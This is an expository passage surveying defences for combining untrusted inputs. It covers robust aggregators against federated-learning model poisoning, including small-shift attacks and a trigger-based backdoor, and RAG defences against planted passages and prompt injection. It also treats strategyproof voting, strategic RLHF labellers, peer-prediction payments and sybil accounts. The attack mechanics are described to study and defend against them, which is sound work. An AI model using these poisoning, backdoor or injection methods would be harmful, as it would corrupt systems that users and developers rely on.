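The sensitivity curve measures how much an input z affects an aggregator's output. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean of the other inputs, so it grows without limit as z does. For the median, it levels off. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024) point out in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* that reducing the worst-case influence also makes an aggregator less precise on clean data. In the extreme case, an aggregator that ignores its inputs can't be manipulated but is useless. Attackers can also use the curve, since its peak marks the most damaging input. In simulations, attacks that Schroth and colleagues designed this way made most robust aggregators ineffective.

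Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, propose capping influence directly. Their centred clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

An update within distance τ of v counts in full, and one farther away counts as if it were at distance τ. With n clients, each can contribute at most τ/n, so if 20% of the updates are planted, together they contribute at most 0.2τ. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this calculation suggests. It holds only when up to 10% of the updates are planted, and at 5% it allows an error of about 14 times the typical distance between two honest updates.

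The same paper shows that the older aggregators can fail even without an attack. If an odd number of honest inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many inputs there are. A more realistic test used handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. With 16 honest clients, each computing its updates from one image at a time, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum produced models with 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. The models had not learned the other eight. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be adequate for ordinary image recognition when each client averages over many images, because the differences between honest updates are then nearly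 normally distributed.

So limiting influence only partly avoids the false positive problem. The updates that describe the rare digits have almost no effect, even though nobody labels those digits as corrupted.

### "A Little Is Enough"

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do damage with updates close to the honest ones, which early work on these aggregators had assumed was impossible. Honest clients train on different examples, so their updates disagree, especially on hard tasks. A colluding group can shift every parameter in its updates by less than this disagreement and repeat the shift in every round.

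A group just short of a majority can do this easily. If 24 of 50 participants collude, the value they plant becomes the median when just two honest updates are farther from the mean in the same direction. If updates are normally distributed, the planted value can be about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. The attackers don't need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the mean and spread from their own data.

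Krum is especially vulnerable because distance becomes uninformative in high dimensions. Suppose honest values vary independently with variance σ² in each of d parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². An update that is one standard deviation from the mean in every parameter is also at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from each honest update, so distance doesn't distinguish it from them. Copies of this update are at distance zero from each other, which gives them the lowest scores.

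Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 20% of participants shifting their parameters by one standard deviation. The model lost 66% of its normal accuracy under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean, but only 28% under plain averaging. Averaging dilutes the planted shift to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the robust rules can give the planted updates more than their 20% share of the weight.

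A smaller shift of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to hide a backdoor. The model worked almost normally but put any image with a bright square in one corner into a category the attacker had chosen. With 24% of participants corrupted, the backdoor worked on more than 80% of marked CIFAR-10 images under each of the three robust rules and on 7% under averaging. Averaging is not a solution either, because a single huge update can ruin the average, and in a further experiment with a larger shift the backdoor succeeded completely under averaging.

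The spectral filters for high-dimensional data should do better against this attack, because a small shift in each of a million parameters adds up to a large variance in one direction. They would still miss a shift that stays within the variance they allow.

### Why one round is not enough

In any single round, a planted update can look exactly like one from an honest client that happened to draw unusual examples. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this limits every rule whose output would stay the same if the clients swapped names between rounds. All four aggregators above are such rules when the server applies them to each round separately. For some training problems, such a rule leaves an error of order εσ²/μ however long training continues, where ε is the contamination fraction, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ measures how sharply the model's error rises around its minimum.

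An honest client's deviations point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel, so after T rounds their sum is about √T standard deviations. A malicious client's steady shift adds up in proportion to T. With a shift of 0.3 standard deviations per round, the total after 100 rounds is 30 standard deviations, compared with about 10 for a typical honest client. After 1,000 rounds, it is 300 compared with about 32.

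*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, in which the server keeps a running sum of each client's updates over a short window and a long one. The server finds a client whose sum is close to those of more than half the others, and removes any client whose sum is too far from that one. It then takes an ordinary average of the remaining updates. SafeguardSGD still relies on detection, but an attacker who stays below the threshold has provably little effect on training.

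In tests on CIFAR-10, four of ten clients shifted their updates by 0.3 standard deviations. SafeguardSGD reached 91.8% accuracy, about the same as training on the honest clients alone. The coordinate-wise median reached 21% and the geometric median 22%. Krum, which isn't designed for four bad clients in ten, reached only 22% with three.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, a test that many papers on defences omit. At one strength the attack escaped detection, but accuracy fell only to 89.3%. When the attack was slightly stronger, the server caught some of the bad clients and accuracy recovered. On a harder version of the task, with 100 categories, the undetected attack reduced accuracy to 60%, about eight points below SafeguardSGD's result against the small-shift attack. The server also had to set the thresholds by running the task on a client known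 to be honest, and such a client may not be available.

Karimireddy and colleagues put the history in the updates themselves. Each honest client sends a running average, called momentum,

m ← (1 − β)g + βm,

where g is its newest update. With β = 0.9 this averages roughly the last ten rounds and reduces the variance of honest updates at least tenfold. An attacker who wants to hide within the honest spread then has much less room. The server can combine these averages with any aggregator that meets the paper's definition of robustness. In tests with five attackers among 25 clients, momentum generally improved all the aggregators, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

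### Changing participants and forecasts

Both methods depend on clients keeping the same identity from round to round. If different clients can be corrupt in each round, the impossibility result applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. SafeguardSGD tolerates some changes of identity if it periodically readmits everyone and starts again. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

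Large federated systems use only some of their clients in each round. If 20% of a large pool is corrupt and the server picks five clients at random, corrupt clients will be the majority in about 6% of rounds. No aggregator that looks only at those five updates can be safe in such a round. Malinovskii (2026) proves in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that robustness is still possible if the system clips the differences between successive updates.

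Time-series filters use more of each client's history. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe FLANDERS, which forecasts the model each client will send next and treats a poorly predicted one as suspect. It runs before the aggregator and doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious. It relies on predictability instead of agreement with the majority, which is meant to let it work even when malicious clients far outnumber honest ones.

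The filter relies on honest clients' updates being more predictable than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues compared an honest and a malicious client over 50 rounds and found the honest one more predictable under all four attacks they tried, though the statistical evidence was weakest for the small-shift attack. A malicious client that drifts steadily from its first round might also be easy to predict, so predictability alone is an uncertain sign of honesty. Clients that have just joined have no history, so the filter needs a separate rule for them.

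The damage also depends on what participants can send. Boudou and colleagues compare clients that can send arbitrary updates with clients that can corrupt only their own training data and must compute their updates properly. They study how much changing one honest training example can alter the model, which governs how well the model works on new data. With f bad clients out of n, corrupted data adds a penalty proportional to f/(n − f). Once a third of the clients are bad, arbitrary updates can add a penalty of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)), even with an otherwise optimal aggregator. With 40% bad clients, the two expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants. A system that could enforce honest computation would therefore limit the damage without inspecting anyone's data.

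### Answering from separate documents

Text has no obvious median. When a language model reads ten passages together, one of them can also determine the whole answer, particularly if it contains a command. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by splitting the passages into groups and having the model answer from each group separately. In the main tests, each group was a single passage. One planted passage can then corrupt only one of the ten answers, whatever it says.

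For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. The system has two methods for this.

The keyword method works as follows.

1. Ask the model to answer from each passage, or to reply that it doesn't know.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each word at most once per answer.
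3. Keep the words whose count reaches a threshold, which for short answers is the smaller of 3 and one fifth of the number of answers.
4. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and have it write the final answer.

If all ten passages produce an answer, a word must appear in at least two answers to be kept, so a word found only in the planted answer is dropped. The protection is weaker for obscure subjects, where fewer passages may produce an answer. If only five do, the threshold falls to one, and a word found only in the planted answer can be kept.

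The other method adds up probabilities as the model writes. For each next word, the model produces one set of probabilities per passage, and the system chooses the word with the highest total. If the lead over the runner-up is too small, the system can instead use the word the model would have chosen without any documents. No probability exceeds 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If "Everest" has a total of 6.1 from the uncorrupted passages and the runner-up has 1.2, one planted passage can't change the choice.

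### What certification means

These limits make it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct. Voting is the simplest case. If one of ten passages is planted and the correct answer leads by more than one vote among the nine honest ones, nothing in the planted passage can change the outcome.

For keywords, the certification procedure sorts the words from honest answers into those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that can't survive, and those whose survival depends on what the attacker does. The model then answers the question with every possible combination of the words in the third group. If every answer is correct, the question counts as certified. If the third group has more than 15 words, the procedure doesn't test the combinations and counts the question as a failure.

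Certification requires the right answer and passages known to be clean, so it can be done on a benchmark but not for a user's live question. But the result holds for any planted text, including text from an attacker who fully understands the defence. Attack tests can't establish this.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of two collections, with one of ten passages planted. One of the collections, RealtimeQA, contains questions about recent news. For these results, they used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer the questions.

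| Questions | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, prompt injection | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA | Probabilities | 62% | 57% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 62% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | Probabilities | 62% | 65% | 29% |

Without a defence, prompt injection reduced accuracy to 5% on RealtimeQA and 8% on Natural Questions. The keyword method prevented nearly all of this damage, but certified accuracy was only about half of measured accuracy. Some of the gap may come from attacks that nobody has tried, and some comes from the proof being conservative. Majority voting on multiple-choice questions did much better, with 81% measured accuracy and 71% certified accuracy, because the attacker can't introduce a new answer. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero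 when five of the ten passages are planted.

### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent set

RobustRAG doesn't use the order of the search results, although search engine developers have spent decades making it hard for a bad page to reach the top. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the ranking as extra evidence. Its system also answers from each document separately, and drops documents that don't help with the question. A second model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. If the probability exceeds 50%, the system links the two documents in a graph of contradictions.

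The result is a graph in which lines connect documents that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them and breaks ties by choosing the set with higher-ranked documents. For example, it chooses documents 1, 2 and 3 over 1, 2 and 5 if both sets are consistent. With 20 documents there are about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. The language model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the answer.

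If the contradiction detector were perfect and fewer than half the documents were planted, the largest consistent set would be exactly the honest documents. Shen and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect detector and at most a fifth of the documents planted, the probability that a planted document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. This guarantee is probabilistic and depends on assumptions, whereas RobustRAG's certified accuracy counts the questions answered correctly under every possible attack.

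The theorem's assumptions are demanding. When eight of ten documents are honest, the detector must report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time, and this limit gets stricter as documents are added. The detector in the experiments was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores don't translate directly into the theorem's error rates, but they give little reason to think the theorem applies.

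The measured results are stronger. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini when a prompt injection replaced one of ten documents. The last task was writing short biographies, which another model scored out of 100.

| Task | Method | No attack | Top document planted | Lowest document planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% |
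| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 67% | 31% | 41% |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG, keywords | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 60% | 65% |
| Biographies | No defence | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG, keywords | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and its advantage is largest on biographies, where a list of keywords is a poor substitute for the documents. It achieves this by returning partly to detection. The final model reads the selected documents in full, so a planted document that is selected can influence the answer as freely as in an undefended system.

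For larger collections, the system draws 20 random pairs of documents, favouring highly ranked ones, and looks for contradictions between the answers from each pair. Shen and colleagues found that this worked reasonably well with 50 documents, even when 40% were planted. But the planted documents were the 20 ranked lowest, which account for less than 4% of the draws with the paper's usual weights. When the planted document was ranked first, accuracy on RealtimeQA with Mistral 7B fell from 72% to 54%. The ranking therefore helps only where it is hard to manipulate, and reaching the top may be easy on a subject with few honest pages, such as hot-dog-eating journalists.

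### What is lost when documents are read apart

Some questions need facts from several documents. For example, one passage may name a company's founder and another may give that person's birthplace. A model that reads each passage separately can't work out where the company's founder was born, so it would abstain both times. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones and defending each step, but they tested only questions that can be answered from a single passage.

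Longer texts also lose detail. With Mistral 7B, the biography score fell from 78 without a defence to 65 with the keyword defence. Combining probabilities instead gave a score of 71 with one setting. A more cautious setting lowered that to 63 but raised the certified score from 46 to 51.

Reading passages in larger groups recovers some of the accuracy lost by reading them separately. On RealtimeQA, combining probabilities lowered clean accuracy by 7 points with one passage per group and did not lower it with three. But with three per group, ten passages form only four groups, so one planted passage affects a quarter of the answers, and certified accuracy falls. With one passage per group, RobustRAG makes ten calls to the model, but it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system because each call reads a single passage.

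Combining answers by agreement also discards information that only one honest source has. If one page contains a correction and the others repeat the original mistake, the keyword method will probably drop the correction, and ReliabilityRAG will choose the larger group that agrees on the mistake. For a question with one right answer, this may be an acceptable tradeoff for resisting a planted page. It is much less suitable for summarising consultation responses, because honest people contradict each other and the largest consistent set would leave out everyone who disagreed with it.

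## Judging the source and its incentives

A hotel's owner and a satisfied guest can post the same five-star review, word for word. Screening the text cannot distinguish the two reviews, and a cap on influence treats them alike. They differ in who wrote them and what the writer stood to gain. On the third view, the system should check who wrote each input and, where it can, reward honest reporting.

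How to handle a source depends on what it wants. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) divides the research into two cases. In the first, sources don't care about the result but bear a cost for supplying data, so the analyst can pay them. In the second, sources care about the result and will distort their data to influence it, and the analyst usually has to work without payments.

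### Five raters and an average

Suppose five people rate a hotel, and each wants the published score to be as close as possible to their own opinion. Their true scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, with a mean of 4. The last rater can make the mean 8 by reporting 28. If the site caps scores at 10, the last rater can raise the mean only to 4.4. The median is 3 in all three cases.

The cap limits the damage from exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, and the other raters can do it too. On a scale from 0 to 10, the five would end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is then 4, which suits the rater whose true score is 4, and the other four can't exaggerate any further. This happens to be the honest mean as well, but the individual scores now suggest that people either love or hate the hotel, when four of the five thought it mediocre.

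### Moulin's theorem

A rater gains nothing by exaggerating when the result is the median. The rater whose true score is 8 wants a result higher than 3, but any report above 3 leaves the median at 3, and a report below 3 could only lower it. The reverse holds for the rater whose true score is 2. A rule is strategyproof if no source can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

This argument assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite result and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, gives the example of housemates choosing a thermostat setting. Preferences might not be single-peaked when a town votes on how much to spend on a bridge. Someone could want the full budget spent or, failing that, nothing, since a half-built bridge is useless.

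The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if voters' preferences are unrestricted and a vote has at least three possible results, the only strategyproof rule that can produce all of them is to let one fixed voter decide. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. As *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) states the result, a rule that treats all n voters alike is strategyproof exactly when it returns the median of their n favourite results and n + 1 fixed values, known as phantoms.

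With five raters there are six phantoms. If three are placed at each extreme, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If they are placed at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the result is 4. The average also ended up at 4 when everybody exaggerated, but this rule produces it from honest reports.

Small details can make a median vulnerable to misreporting, such as the usual practice of averaging the middle two values when the number of reports is even. If two raters want 0 and 1, honest reports give 0.5, but the first rater can bring the result to 0 by reporting −1. Adding one fixed, fictitious report solves this.

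A more basic limit is that a strategyproof rule gets people to report the result they want, which isn't always what they believe. The five raters wanted the published score to match their opinion, so they reported what they believed. A hotel owner wants five stars whatever the hotel is like, and under the median the owner's best report is still five stars. The median limits the owner to one rater's influence, but it doesn't get the owner to reveal what they know.

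### Reports with several parts

Moulin's result does not fully carry over to inputs with several parts, such as model updates. One natural extension of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that people can game it.

Each report pulls the result towards itself with the same force at any distance, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. With three reports, the pulls must be 120 degrees apart. Suppose the first report is so far to the right that it always pulls to the right. The second report then confines the result to a fixed line, and the third decides where on the line it stops. If the third rater reports their true target, a line drawn from the result to that target meets the fixed line at 60 degrees, so the result isn't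 at the point on the fixed line nearest to the target. A false report can move the result to that nearest point, so an honest report leaves it about 1.15 times as far from the target as a false one could.

That factor can be as large as one likes if the other reports lie nearly along a line. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think strong incentives of this kind are unlikely in practice, because the rater's target has to be in a very particular place. They also prove a limit for large crowds whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The factor is then at most about

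(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ),

where Λ measures how lopsided the distribution is. (It compares how sharply the average distance to the reports curves upwards in the steepest and the flattest direction.) If Λ is 1, lying gains nothing. At 4 the factor is 1.25, and at 100 it is about 5.

Polarised opinions make the distribution lopsided, and people who lie gain most by reporting opinions closer to the main line of division than their own. If many people do this, the reports become more polarised and people gain even more by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could become a vicious cycle in which every issue except the most divisive one drops out of consideration.

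The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for a rater who wants the result as close as possible to a target, although a group can still gain by coordinating. But it can give absurd answers. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, so none gets any money. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

### Strategic feedback to language models

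Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function that predicts the labellers' choices, then train the model to earn more reward. Most methods assume that labellers are honest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) instead treats them as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers.

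*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a labeller gaining by misreporting their preferences. One labeller cares only about the first of two qualities, and another only about the second. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, and answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B of ¾, so the system learns to give A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, A's apparent total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the system learns to give B. The first labeller's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, while the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

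In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost worthless to the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But strategyproof methods, under which no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, can also serve the group poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case.

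The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one labeller, which works badly when everyone else disagrees with that labeller, or choose between two fixed options, which works badly when both are poor. These are extreme cases, and the loss would be much smaller if labellers mostly agreed. The theorem still rules out a method that is both strategyproof and close to optimal for every possible group.

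The paper's compromise estimates each labeller's reward function separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each feature's weight. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Under this method, a labeller's possible gain from lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

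This requires the extra assumption that the model can have any combination of average feature values within fixed limits. The assumption fails if being more cautious always makes a model less helpful. It also fails in the example of A and B, where more of one quality means less of the other.

The accuracy guarantee also requires a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss is √(d/k) + k√(d/n), for d features, k labellers and n comparisons each. With 10 features and 100 labellers, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons per labeller. The bound is therefore of little use at realistic sizes, though the method may do better in practice.

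*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Kleine Buening and colleagues let labellers manipulate how often they choose one answer over another, which expresses how strongly they prefer it. If labellers always choose the same answer in a given comparison, and can manipulate only which one they choose, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. The remaining deviation is small when labellers are decisive about every question. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from letting people express intensity, as it did with the rater who reported 28.

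### Paying for accuracy

Sources that don't care about the result have a different temptation, which is to save effort. The obvious remedy is to pay them according to accuracy, but the analyst doesn't know the truth. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, compare each report with an estimate from everybody else's data. Worker i reports yᵢ and receives

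cᵢ − dᵢ × (yᵢ − estimate without i)².

If the workers' errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared gap between a worker's answer and the estimate is the variance of the worker's own error plus the variance of the estimate. The worker controls only the first, so their best level of effort doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

The analyst chooses dᵢ to make the desired effort worthwhile. Suppose spending e dollars on a measurement gives an error variance of 1/e. The worker then loses d/e in expected payment and e in effort, and minimises the total by spending √d. To get $5 of effort, the analyst sets d at 25. If the estimate from the others has a variance of 0.05, the expected deduction is 25 × (0.2 + 0.05) = $6.25. Setting c at $11.25 makes the expected payment $5, which exactly covers the effort.

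This is about as good as a payment scheme can be, but it requires the analyst to know how effort affects each worker's accuracy and the workers to submit what they measured. If the workers could agree to report 7 without measuring anything, every gap would be zero and they would all receive the maximum payment.

When a fact can be checked on the spot, the remaining problem is not lying but getting the right people to take part. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues consider a survey of body weight in which people step on a scale. How much people mind being weighed may depend on their weight. In one example, half the population needs no payment to be weighed, a quarter needs at least $4 and a quarter at least $8, and the budget is $7 per person. The analyst lets each person choose between being weighed for certain for $7.20 and an 80% chance of being weighed for $8. Only the most reluctant group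 prefers the second offer, and each measurement from that group counts 1.25 times to make up for the fifth of the group that is not weighed.

### Sharing data without payment

Organisations that pool data are tempted both to save effort and to invent data. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies participants who all want to know the same average and can each collect measurements at a cost.

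Suppose there are 25 participants, each measurement costs 0.01, and measurements have a standard deviation of 10. A participant's total cost is the expected squared error of their estimate plus what they spend on data. Working alone, each would collect 100 measurements, for a total cost of 2. If they each collect 20 and share everything, the cost falls to 0.4 each. But a participant who collects nothing and uses the others' 480 measurements has a cost of only 0.21. If everyone reasons this way, the group collects only 100 measurements in total.

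Requiring 20 measurements from each participant doesn't help if participants can make them up. A cheat could take five real measurements, fit a bell curve to them and generate the other 15 from it. The paper's mechanism therefore makes the quality of what each participant gets back depend on what they submit.

1. Collect the submissions of all the other participants, 480 measurements in the example.
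2. Draw 20 of these at random as a check set, and return them to the participant unchanged.
3. Find the difference between the average of the participant's submission and the average of the check set. Square it, and multiply it by a fixed factor, which is at least 20 here.
4. Add random noise with that variance to each of the other 460 measurements, and return them along with the variance of the noise.
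5. The participant averages all the data, giving the noisy measurements less weight.

An honest participant's average typically differs from the check set's by a little over 3 (a mean square of 10). The noise then has a variance of at least 200, on top of the measurements' own 100, so each noisy measurement is worth at most a third of a clean one. For a cheat with five real measurements, the mean square difference rises to 25 or more, and each noisy measurement is worth at most a sixth of a clean one. A cheat who invents every measurement and misses by 30 gets almost nothing useful back except the check set.

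The deterrent therefore reduces accuracy somewhat for honest participants too. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that the group's total cost is at most twice the minimum. In the example, that means at most 20, compared with 50 if everyone worked alone. The proof covers participants who want a good estimate for themselves, but not a competitor who would gain from misleading the others.

Honesty is each participant's best choice only if the others are honest too. The participants could instead all add the same number to their data and subtract it at the end. None of them would look unusual or lose anything, but an outsider who used the pooled data would get the wrong answer.

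Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, prove that no worthwhile mechanism of this type can make honesty the best choice whatever the other participants do. They also let costs differ between participants, which makes checking more expensive. If one hospital can collect some kind of data far more cheaply than the rest, it would be efficient for that hospital to collect all of it, but then there would be nothing to compare its data with. Other hospitals must therefore collect some too, at a higher cost. In the worst case, the total cost rises by a factor of order √m for m participants, compared with a scheme in which everybody is honest.

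### When every report shifts together

Comparing reports fails if the source can influence what all the reporters see. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies landowners who are paid for storing carbon in soil. A landowner can dry the site before the measurement, and seven of the eight prediction models in the study give higher carbon readings for drier soil. These models then agree on a wrong answer, even though none of their reports has been falsified.

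Drying can be detected because it changes the models' readings by different amounts. Suppose one unit of drying adds 1 to the first model's reading and 3 to the second's. Readings of 22 and 26 then imply 2 units of drying and a true value of 20. If each unit added 2 to both, readings of 24 and 24 could mean dried soil with a true value of 20 or undisturbed soil with a true value of 24. Song and colleagues prove that a settlement rule that uses only the reports and never pays an honest landowner less for more carbon can deter drying if and only if the models' responses are not all equal.

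In a test on 37,280 European soil samples with a simulated moisture effect, methods that ignored drying credited landowners with up to 57% too much carbon, while the estimate that allowed for it was nearly unbiased. However, that estimate was less accurate when nobody had cheated, and only modestly good at detecting drying. The method works only if each model's response to drying has already been measured, and its guarantee doesn't cover colluding reporters. If a landowner had a second way to affect the readings, the method would need a further model that responds differently.

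### How a screen changes what people report

An outlier screen can also give people a reason to misreport, because their input counts only if it is close to everyone else's. Suppose the hotel site drops any score more than 3 points from the median and averages the rest. From the scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, it drops the 8 and publishes 3. If the last rater knows the rule and reports 6 instead, the site keeps the score and publishes 3.6, which is closer to the rater's honest score of 8.

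The screen has replaced this rater's reason to exaggerate under the plain average with a reason to understate, so the rater still gains by misreporting. An owner's friend who privately thinks the hotel deserves a 3 can also report 6, so the screen stops only dissenters who are candid or don't know the rule. There may also be a feedback effect, because if dissenters move towards the expected median, the spread of scores shrinks, and a screen that sets its threshold from the spread will tighten it.

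Money has the same effect. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people assess each other, notes that if a system rewards consensus, participants who expect a biased consensus have a reason to match it. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, a worker who believed the answer was 8 but expected the others to average 3 would lose 25d by saying so. This can't happen within their model, because everyone's errors centre on the truth. But reviewers and people responding to a consultation often disagree without anyone being mistaken.

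*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) improves on this by paying more for agreement on uncommon answers. Suppose 90% of restaurants get the answer "clean" and 10% "dirty". The scheme pays 1/0.9, or about 1.11, when two inspectors both answer "clean", and 1/0.1, or 10, when both answer "dirty". An inspector who hasn't visited has an expected payment of 1 with either answer, so subtracting 1 from every payment removes the reward for guessing. An inspector who has seen a dirty kitchen expects the other inspector to have seen it too, so reporting it pays very well, but an inspector who is the only one to see the problem still loses money by reporting it.

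It is better, where possible, to compare reports with what later happens. *COBRA* (2025) considers a system that repeatedly chooses between options described by their sellers and then observes how well its choice turned out. The system uses the other sellers' records to learn how descriptions relate to results, and drops a seller from later rounds if the results fall too far short of that seller's descriptions. This gives sellers a reason to be honest and doesn't penalise unusual descriptions that prove accurate. The method requires feedback on outcomes, which a chatbot answering a question about hotels rarely gets.

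### Provenance, personhood and reputation

The other half of the third view is to check who an input comes from. Three kinds of check are common, and each proves less than people tend to assume.

With signed provenance, a publisher digitally signs content using a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed this exact content and that nobody has altered it since. Linking the key to a real organisation requires something more, such as a certificate from a trusted authority. A signature linked in this way is much stronger evidence of who published the content than a name in the text, which anyone can type, but it doesn't show that the content is true. Thomas Germain's page about eating hot dogs appeared under his own name, and a signature would have confirmed only that he wrote it. The 31 companies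 in Microsoft's report on recommendation poisoning could have signed their prompts too.

Proof of personhood is meant to ensure that each account belongs to a different human being, using identity documents, biometric scans or vouching by existing members. A sound check can establish this without revealing who the person is. The person may still have a stake in the outcome, and may not have written the input themselves, since people can sell or lend their accounts or let software run them. Identity checks can also deter honest contributors who have reasons to stay anonymous.

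A source's reputation is evidence of its past behaviour, and also gives it something to lose. Suppose a review site earns $100 a month from its readers' trust, expects to do so for two more years, and has an even chance of losing all of that income if it publishes one false review. Its expected loss is $1,200, so it would profit from publishing the review only if the bribe were larger than that. The deterrent weakens as the site gets closer to shutting down, and fails if the owner can start again under a new name. Requiring new accounts to build trust slowly discourages owners from starting again, but it also holds back honest newcomers.

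*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) builds something like reputation into language model training. The platform adjusts the weight of each worker's feedback over time. This is meant to give honest workers more long-term influence or pay than they could get by misreporting.

Choosing whose input counts can change the result considerably, even when nobody is lying. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed labellers who gave highly inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many such answers don't express real preferences. But the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so removing these labellers does more than reduce random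 noise.

### One person with many accounts

The median's safety depends on each person submitting only one report. A rater whose true score is 8 could pull the median toward 8 by opening more accounts and reporting 8 from each.

| Extra accounts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 |

With four extra accounts, this rater completely controls the median, while the mean has not yet reached 6. Every report states the rater's honest opinion, so the content contains nothing false to detect.

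Sybils undermine the comparison schemes too. A worker with two accounts could submit the same invented figure from both, and each would help set the benchmark for the other. In the data-sharing mechanism, a company posing as several participants would supply part of its own check set.

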